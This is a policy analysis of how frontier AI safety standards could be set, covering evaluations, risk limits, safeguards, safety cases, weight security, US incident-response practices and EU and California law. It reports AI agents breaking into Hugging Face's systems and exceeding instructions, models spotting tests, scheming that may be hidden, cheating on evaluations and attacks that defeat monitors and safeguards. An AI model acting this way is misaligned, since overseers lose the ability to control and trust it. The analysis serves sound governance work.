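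METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So experts can make a reasonable decision when the main measurement fails, but other experts could weigh the same evidence differently. Arguments from the trend are also least reliable for models that break it, which are the models a safety rule most needs to catch.

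Even a perfectly scored test shows only what a model did under the test's conditions. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its users will later have. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter the result. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

A bridge engineer can deal with this kind of uncertainty by loading a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. An evaluator can similarly test a model with its refusals removed, a generous computing budget and many attempts. But nobody knows how much effort is enough, because that depends on techniques users may discover after release.

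The score then has to predict performance on real tasks, which, unlike most test problems, often have vague goals and results that are hard to measure. Studies in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it are more realistic, but they are slow and expensive. Studies of weapons-related tasks can also be a security risk.

To turn a capability test into a pass mark, a standard would have to specify at least:

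- the tasks and the agent software
- how much effort the evaluator must put into drawing out the model's abilities
- how to score cheating
- whether the limit applies to the central estimate or to the whole confidence interval
- which score corresponds to which level of harm

A committee could decide now how to score cheating and treat uncertainty. It could also require evaluators to publish the result under each reasonable convention, as METR did. But nobody can yet justify a standard for how much effort an evaluation needs or how its results relate to harm, so even a precisely worded pass mark would be a guess.

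### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

British nuclear rules, like those in aviation, limit risk directly. The regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Frontier developers' capability thresholds can't be compared with these figures.

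Choosing a limit for AI risk is mainly a question of values, because experiments can't show how many deaths a society should tolerate for a technology's benefits. Ziosi and colleagues therefore classify this choice as a conflict with established risk management, and reserve "unsettled science" for modelling risks with little historical data. Congress could set a limit for frontier AI this year, as regulators have for aviation, but nobody could tell whether a model met it.

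Accident records are little help in estimating the risk of very rare events. If a type of system has run for n years without an accident, the highest annual accident rate that remains plausible (at 95% confidence) is about 3/n, by a standard statistical rule. Twenty accident-free years would rule out only rates above about 15% a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 accident-free years. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a good record for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

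Engineers who lack accident data break an accident into steps and estimate each one. Nuclear analysts work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, and forwards from a first failure to its possible results. Researchers have started to do the same for AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method in which analysts choose a scenario, divide it into a sequence of events, estimate how often each would happen without AI, and use test results to estimate how much an AI model changes those figures. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

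Cybercrime suits this approach because criminals attack companies every day, which produces plenty of data. Analysts would depend much more on expert opinion for a pandemic caused with an AI model's help, or for a model escaping human control.

Suppose experts divide a catastrophe into three steps: a group tries to use a model for an attack, the model gets it past the main technical obstacle, and the attack then succeeds. Their best estimates multiply to 1 in 100,000 a year. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 2.7 million to about 1 in 3,700. Under the British nuclear limits, the first would be broadly acceptable and the second unacceptable. The errors may partly cancel out, but not if the experts share a mistaken assumption.

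The EU's Code of Practice lets developers express a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. This avoids false precision, but two developers can use the same word for very different risks.

A standard would also need a unit for measuring risk. Aviation standards use failures per flight hour, but frontier AI has no obvious equivalent. If the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per model per year and companies ran 100 models, the combined chance would be about 1% a year, assuming the risks were independent. A legislature that accepted the limit for each model might still find the total unacceptable.

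The worst outcomes are also difficult to assess. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite, so multiplying severity by probability gives the same answer for every model. The paper suggests the British principle of reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This may not solve the problem, because no effort is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss. A regulator would first have to put a finite value on the worst case.

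Like the negligence test, the principle lets a regulator judge one safeguard at a time, but the regulator would need to know roughly how much that safeguard reduces the risk.

### Showing that safeguards are sufficient

If a developer admits that its model could help someone make a weapon and relies on safeguards to prevent this, a standard would have to specify what evidence shows that the safeguards are strong enough.

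Current safeguards fail fairly often under determined attack. In one public competition, participants produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Safeguards are still useful because most users never try to defeat them, but these failures make it difficult to choose a pass mark. If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A blocking rate therefore means little unless the standard also specifies how many attempts an attacker could make before the company noticed.

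Developers usually combine several safeguards. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 0.01%. If the same tricks get past both, they still miss 1%. Evaluators would need experience with real attacks to estimate this overlap, and many of these safeguards are too new for them to have much.

Some safeguards also lose their effect. Machine unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Ziosi and colleagues found that existing techniques suppress harmful abilities in most situations, but attackers can restore them through prompts or further training. Removing dangerous material from the training data may have a longer-lasting effect for complex subjects such as science, but it seems to work less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Monitoring can also become less accurate as users and models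 change. A standard would therefore have to require repeat tests, but the right interval between them is unknown.

#### When the model may recognise a test

Safety tests, such as car crash tests, normally rely on the tested object behaving the same way in use, but some AI models can apparently recognise an evaluation. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, didn't consider its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 reliable evidence of the model's alignment because of how often the model remarked that it might be in a test.

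If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 test runs, it probably misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs like those, by the statistical rule above. But if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, that figure doesn't measure how often it misbehaves in real use. More test runs wouldn't help unless evaluators could make them indistinguishable from real use.

The same problem affects evidence that a safeguard works. OpenAI and Apollo reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues cite this result as an example of risk reduction. The reduction would be very good news if it held outside the tests, but the training might also have made the model better at noticing when it is being tested.

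A model that shows little misbehaviour could be safer, or it could be better at hiding what it does. A standard that awarded a pass for a clean result would treat both cases alike. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

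METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle which explanation is right, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It values OpenAI's monitoring of models used inside the company and its practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, which leaves the model with less pressure to conceal its intentions. A standard could require both practices now, along with access for outside evaluators, but nobody can yet specify what the evaluators would have to find to declare the safeguards sufficient.

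### The missing standards for safety cases

When a single test can't show whether a system is safe enough for a particular use, a developer can combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for that use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and military suppliers now use them too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks.

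Other industries have rules about what a safety case must achieve. British regulations from 1992 require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations. In the car industry, the standard ISO 26262 defines safety levels. A manufacturer assesses how dangerous a failure would be, works out which level applies, and must then reduce the risk as that level requires.

Developers in other fields can derive specific safety requirements from established laws and standards, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Feakins and colleagues consider this one of the biggest obstacles. An AI company can write a long and careful safety case, but an outside reviewer has no agreed basis for rejecting it.

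The existing drafts also differ from safety cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues object that they concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer argues that the model is safe because tests haven't found anything seriously wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights provide only part of the evidence. One published template for AI supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

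Their own example starts from the goal that a frontier system won't lead to a catastrophe. For two dangers, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons, they argue for the controls used during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the developer would first look at the training data. Since it can't remove every dangerous fact from so much text, it would train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further protection where that training fails, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The method makes gaps easier to find, but it doesn't show how large the remaining risk is or whether anybody should accept it.

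Feakins and colleagues also reject a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed rules. Under Britain's goal-based regulation, a safety case is an argument that one specific system meets the goal, so it has to change when the system does. This is a good objection to a universal checklist, but it's compatible with a standard for constructing and reviewing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues themselves want industry standards for the hazards behind companies' safety levels.

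Ziosi and colleagues are less sure that safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers designed them for mature technologies, and they become less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A well-organised document could then create a false sense of safety. That danger is real, but a developer has to justify a release somehow, and a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. A committee could standardise the document's structure long before it could agree on how low a risk the document must demonstrate.

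### Agreement on what to study

Feakins and colleagues trace some of the interest in safety cases to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 international agenda for AI safety research. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to update it. They included researchers from universities and government safety institutes, as well as employees of American and Chinese AI companies. They reported a high level of agreement on research priorities.

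Competitors evidently can agree on a technical agenda, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an international forum. But they agreed on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on a limit that could stop a release. Their priorities also match the gaps in measurement and safeguards quite closely. They described AI evaluation as an immature field whose tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, and wanted practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

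The participants also wrote, in the summary of their report, that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They were more cautious in the detailed text, where they wrote that developers could likely have prevented "some" incidents through established techniques such as adversarial testing and monitoring, but didn't estimate how many. Even the cautious version is a reason not to wait for research before requiring anything, because a developer that neglects an established precaution probably won't adopt a new one just because it works better.

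How much of the remaining work is research rather than implementation depends on the danger. The participants considered the science comparatively mature for preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, where the main needs are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. For biological weapons, they still wanted better studies of how much a model helps an attacker. A legislature could reasonably require the established precautions against abuse images now and wait to set a threshold for biological weapons capabilities until evaluators can defend one.

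## Which security practices are ready to be standardised

A committee that can't agree on how dangerous a model is could still agree on how a developer should guard it. Security standards mostly concern how a company manages its own computers, such as who can copy a file, which addresses a test machine can reach and how soon the company reports a break-in. An auditor can check these without estimating how much a model would help a novice build a weapon.

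Security engineers can also borrow from decades of work. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance on handling computer security incidents back to 1991. NIST first published the current guide, SP 800-61, in 2004 and last revised it in 2025.

Security and safety overlap. A thief who steals a model can remove its refusals, so weak security can undo good safety work. An AI agent (a model that can take actions by itself) may also be skilled enough at hacking to become the attacker, and older security standards help much less with that threat.

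### What developers have to protect

The most valuable target is the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Developers must also protect the systems that train their models, including data centres, code and passwords. NIST has released a draft, SP 800-239, that compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres to find gaps in their security. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility between the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, with more emphasis on the operator. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026 and intends the draft as groundwork for later guidelines. Such documents can gain legal force over time. Federal contractors, for example, must now implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

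Test environments, or "sandboxes", have to keep an agent in as well as attackers out. An evaluator may be testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off, so a sandbox strong enough for the last model may be too weak for the next one.

### How secure the weights should be

RAND, an American research organisation, published a widely used scale for weight security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale defines each level by the attackers a developer at that level could probably stop.

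| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and similar organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Developers' public claims are mostly about the middle of this scale. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated attackers outside government but not the most capable states, a goal that roughly matches level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND levels for particular dangerous capabilities, which is different from claiming to have reached them.

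RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A state determined to steal a model can use software flaws nobody else knows about, recruit an employee or tamper with hardware before delivery. The developer can't lock the weights away because it has to load them onto many machines to serve customers.

A standard could adopt the scale now, since the standard only has to specify the attacker and can let developers choose their defences. Verifying that a developer has reached a given level is harder. Hired hackers can show that a developer has failed by getting in, but a stronger team might still succeed where they don't. Ordinary security firms can imitate criminals fairly well, but it probably takes an intelligence service to imitate a foreign one.

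### How other industries enforce security standards

RAND researchers have also studied how other industries get companies to follow security standards. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also reviewed existing research and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They identified four elements that a regime needs:

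- a leading organisation with enough authority, money and expertise
- security requirements that tell companies what to protect and how well
- verification, for instance through audits and mandatory reports
- enforcement, through penalties or the loss of a benefit such as a government contract

Regimes that were weak in one or more of these elements had less compliance and more frequent security gaps. A finished standard would supply only the second element. Verification could come fairly quickly, because established security firms already audit other industries. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics wonder why OpenAI and Anthropic rely so heavily on small research organisations such as METR instead of these firms.

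Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the people affected. They then compare four ways of securing frontier AI.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
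| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but the researchers explain their reasoning. An industry body has to attract members, so it may write lenient requirements, but companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. SAFA would face the same trade-off.

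Under the strictest approach, Congress would create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. A developer would register its model and assess its own security, and the government would assign the model to a risk tier. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval and, after that, undergo inspections and regular audits. Of the four approaches, this is the only one that Mitch and colleagues explicitly intend to protect against hostile states. The approach would rely partly on NIST standards that did not yet exist, but the institute could start with NIST's existing catalogue for basic controls.

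### The ten practices of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. On 16 October, three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

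The practices fall into five phases. Suppose a developer leaves an agent to solve programming problems overnight, and the agent finds a forgotten password and logs in to another company's server.

1. **Prepare.** Before the test, the developer limits the agent's access to what the task needs, blocks connections to unapproved addresses and tells the agent what is off limits. It practises its response, and senior leaders decide whether the risk is acceptable.
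2. **Detect.** The developer monitors the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. It may also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't.
3. **Respond.** The developer shuts the agent down, pauses similar agents and cancels the password. It preserves the evidence, including actions that the agent tried and the system rejected. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them.
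4. **Recover.** The developer rebuilds the affected systems from clean copies and fixes the flaw. It might replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. It also records what risk remains.
5. **Report.** The developer tells the other company and meets any legal reporting duties. It then volunteers details to NIST's CAISSI and the NSA, and tells the public where appropriate.

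Much of this comes from SP 800-61 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and the agencies label many of the practices with the parts of the framework they use. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI also drew on its own experience of testing frontier models and on feedback from members of a NIST consortium group on monitoring and containing agents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had already matched its own guide, *AI Incident Response* (2026), to SP 800-61 in March.

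### What is new

*США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the practices as a checklist of existing methods with nothing fundamentally new. That is largely fair for the individual controls, but the agencies had to define a new kind of incident. In what they call a "control incident", an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The system is the source of the incident rather than the target, as it would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An unauthorised payment could qualify even if the agent hacked nothing. The agencies also define near-misses, so that developers can learn from an escape that almost happened.

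Existing procedures fall short when an agent causes an incident. Responders often contain an attack by disconnecting one machine, but an agent may be working through several connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently under similar conditions. Japan's AI Safety Institute worries that a company that can't tell how far a problem has spread may shut down far more than it needs to.

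The most original practice concerns recovery from incidents during training. Unlike a server, a model might learn from how its developer responds to an incident. If the developer penalises only the misbehaviour it can see, the model could learn to hide the rest. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the misbehaviour nor make it harder to detect next time. This is a sensible aim, but researchers don't yet have a reliable way to check whether a developer has achieved it.

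The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in text that the agent reads. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security: responders usually don't know why an agent acted when they discover an incident, but they can find out whose credentials it used. Whether prompt injection was the cause makes little difference in the first hour, since responders should cancel the credentials either way. It matters more for statistics, because two companies could classify the same event differently until an investigation is finished.

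In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are for developers and evaluators. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His objection is slightly unfair, because the agencies ask developers to notify affected parties and set up channels for receiving their reports. But outside companies get little guidance on protecting themselves.

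### How specific the practices are

Johnson calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test sandboxes. But it is only 14 pages long, and many of its practices leave the hardest decision to the developer.

| Subject | What an auditor could check now | What a standard would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Whether test machines can reach only approved addresses | Which exceptions are acceptable |
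| Logs | Whether the agent can alter them | How much to keep, and for how long |
| Severity | Whether the developer has a scoring system | A scale that all developers share |
| Reporting | Whether the developer told those affected | A deadline |
| Monitoring | Whether monitors cover every layer | How often a monitor may miss something |
| Restarting | Whether leaders approved it and recorded the risk | How much risk they may accept |

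A committee could standardise the practices in the first four rows without new science. Participants in the 2026 Singapore meeting thought established techniques could have prevented some recent incidents, so even basic requirements would probably help. The agencies list severity scores as future work.

Legislators are already choosing reporting deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would require serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that a Senate bill would set the same limit for the Pentagon's big AI suppliers. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers only to share details with the public "as early as feasible". According to TechRadar, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. A 72-hour rule should have prevented that delay if OpenAI knew about the breach. But a deadline that starts at discovery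 wouldn't have helped with the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, because it went undetected for 72 days.

Deadlines suit only some kinds of communication. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal reports to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A law can set the deadline and contents of a formal report, but a useful exchange also depends on companies volunteering information that the report doesn't have to include.

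Monitoring is much less ready to standardise. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI alone, and ask developers to attack their own monitors and to assume that a model's output may contain something designed to defeat those monitors. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop preferred a combination of people, technical controls and AI, but a standard would need to specify how reliable that combination must be.

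Containment has one advantage over dangerous capabilities in that evaluators can count the failures. Lebanon 24 cites a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. A standard could in principle set a maximum rate, as aviation rules do. But the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and a more capable model might escape more often from the same sandbox.

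The agencies ask only that senior leaders be satisfied with the risk before a test restarts, so each developer would still set its own risk limit, as it does in its safety framework.

### What the speed of the guidance shows

The three agencies published the practices about three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the work had started earlier. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for better AI incident response in July 2025, and NIST cited that request when it published the practices. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented the problem of managing AI incidents at a NIST workshop two months before the break-in.

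The October document was not the first official advice about agents, although the National Law Review describes it that way. In April, the NSA joined Australian and other agencies in publishing guidance on adopting agents carefully (NSA, 2026). The summer's incidents probably made the October document more urgent and influenced its focus, but the agencies had begun working on the subject before July.

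The agencies could also move quickly because they didn't need a consensus. They wrote the text themselves and took feedback, and they could leave severity scores for later. A committee writing a consensus standard would have to hear out objections first, and would find it harder to postpone a shared severity scale, since comparing incidents across companies is one of the main reasons to have a standard.

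Even NIST's own basic guide to incident response, SP 800-61, will take longer to change. Its last two versions came out in 2012 and 2025, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from 2 November, lists an update as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split the guide in two, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

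The October practices are good evidence that agencies can write guidance quickly when they have earlier work to adapt, but weak evidence that anyone can write a consensus standard that fast. Guidance can still affect companies before a standard exists. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, even though the agencies expressly decline to give legal advice. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If an agent escaped through an unrestricted network connection, a court could ask why the developer had ignored published advice to restrict such connections.

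## What happened where laws came before standards

The October practices had no law behind them, but the European Union started with a law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set out general duties with dates and relied on others to supply the details in time. For "high-risk" systems, the standards were late and the EU postponed the duties. For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice instead and kept to its dates. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that need much less technical detail.

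### Europe's late standards

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Most are not frontier models. The European delay is therefore evidence about how laws and standards committees work together, but it provides little evidence about tests for weapons knowledge.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires the company to manage the software's risks, check its training data, let people oversee it, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the software, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets these requirements. The Act doesn't specify how accurate the software has to be. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards.

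In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by 30 April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so meeting the deadline would have given companies about 15 months to adapt.

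JTC 21 missed the deadline. A Substack post by adamleonsmith attributes the delay partly to the number and complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources and an already tight timetable. It adds that JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which slowed agreement, and that some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so JTC 21 could not simply adopt the international text.

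In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their approval procedure. Normally, national members vote and comment on a draft during a public enquiry, the committee revises it, and the members then hold a formal vote. Now a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary" and says the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts.

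The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because when a draft skips the formal vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A standard could therefore be published with a serious mistake that someone had already pointed out. OMB's definition of consensus requires a fair hearing of objections, but some objections would be heard only after the decision to publish.

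One of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, was adopted more than 14 months after the original deadline, on 12 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Quality management was probably one of the easier subjects, because a standard on it mostly covers how a company organises its work. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes another document that JTC 21 is preparing, which will explain how its standards relate to one another and to the Act.

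A published standard gains legal effect only when its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission has the reference published, and companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the law.

Missing standards can cost companies money. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, a company that follows harmonised standards may assess its own product. Without those standards, the company generally has to pay an outside body to assess it.

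### The new dates

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The start dates would depend on when standards or other official guidance became available. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that this support was available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they would start 12 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. The final dates would apply even if the support was still missing.

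This was close to a standards-first law with a deadline. The duties would have started sooner if the standards had been finished early, but late standards could not have delayed them indefinitely. For stand-alone systems, the Commission's confirmation would have brought the duties forward only if it came before 2 June 2027.

The European Parliament and the member states replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They kept the two latest dates in the proposal, which delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for AI built into regulated products by a year. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started.

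Officials openly linked the delay to the missing standards. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the extra time as a chance for policymakers to write standards, tools and guidelines. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, similarly writes in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that companies should have the necessary standards before the requirements apply.

Fixed dates are easier to plan around than a date that depends on a committee. With fixed dates, the duties will apply in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing, unless legislators move the date again. But companies have now seen legislators change a deadline less than a week before it arrived, which gives them a reason to put off expensive preparations. Until the duties apply, someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool has to rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

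### A code of practice for general-purpose models

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. No harmonised standard covered this work, so the Act required the Commission's AI Office to organise a code of practice.

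Drafting began on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, led the writing, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. After three drafts, the Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. The process took a little over nine months and finished about ten weeks late, but three weeks before the duties began.

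The Code's safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it agrees to do roughly the following:

1. Write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office.
2. Identify the model's risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk through tests and risk modelling, usually with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
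4. Compare the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Put safeguards in place, and protect the model's weights.
6. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the release.
7. Report serious incidents, with deadlines of between two and 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

The developer makes the decision in step 4, and a consensus standard would limit its discretion. A public authority at least sees the reasoning in the step 6 report.

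Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in some other way. Even signatories don't get the formal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would give them.

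The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not had these powers long enough to show whether it would overrule a company that considered its own risk acceptable, so nobody knows yet how much the missing limit in step 4 matters in practice.

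The Code was written much faster than JTC 21's standards, partly because its chairs didn't need a consensus, just as the agencies behind the October practices didn't. The chairs also had far fewer companies to satisfy. The Code is still good evidence that a legal deadline can get a usable document written in under a year.

### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and places extra duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer that breaks the reporting and disclosure rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

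*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, explains SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to more detailed rules. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies check what the companies claim.

Disclosure has improved somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so it has no obvious reason to flatter the companies. The index also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

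More disclosure hasn't made the companies easy to compare. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists ten matters on which a large developer must describe its approach, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk and its use of "industry-consensus best practices". One developer can base its threshold on how much a model helps a novice and another on how often the model refuses requests, and both comply with the law. The requirement on consensus practices adds little until the industry agrees on some.

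Models that a company uses internally raise the same problem. Large developers must send California a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds little guidance on what information developers should give. It proposes four categories: the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards, and who is in charge. A common form based on these categories would make the summaries easier to compare without requiring agreement on an acceptable level of risk.

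#### Undefined terms and unreported incidents

Some of the law's vaguest words affect its deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. Suppose a monitor flags an agent's behaviour on 1 March, an engineer reads the alert on 10 March, and an investigation confirms the incident on 25 March. The report could be due on 16 March, 25 March or 9 April, depending on which event counts as discovery. California could fix this by adding a one-sentence definition to the law, without a technical standard.

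The definition of an incident matters more. According to the National Law Review's summary, SB 53 covers a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so whether SB 53 required a report would depend largely on whether their behaviour amounted to such deception.

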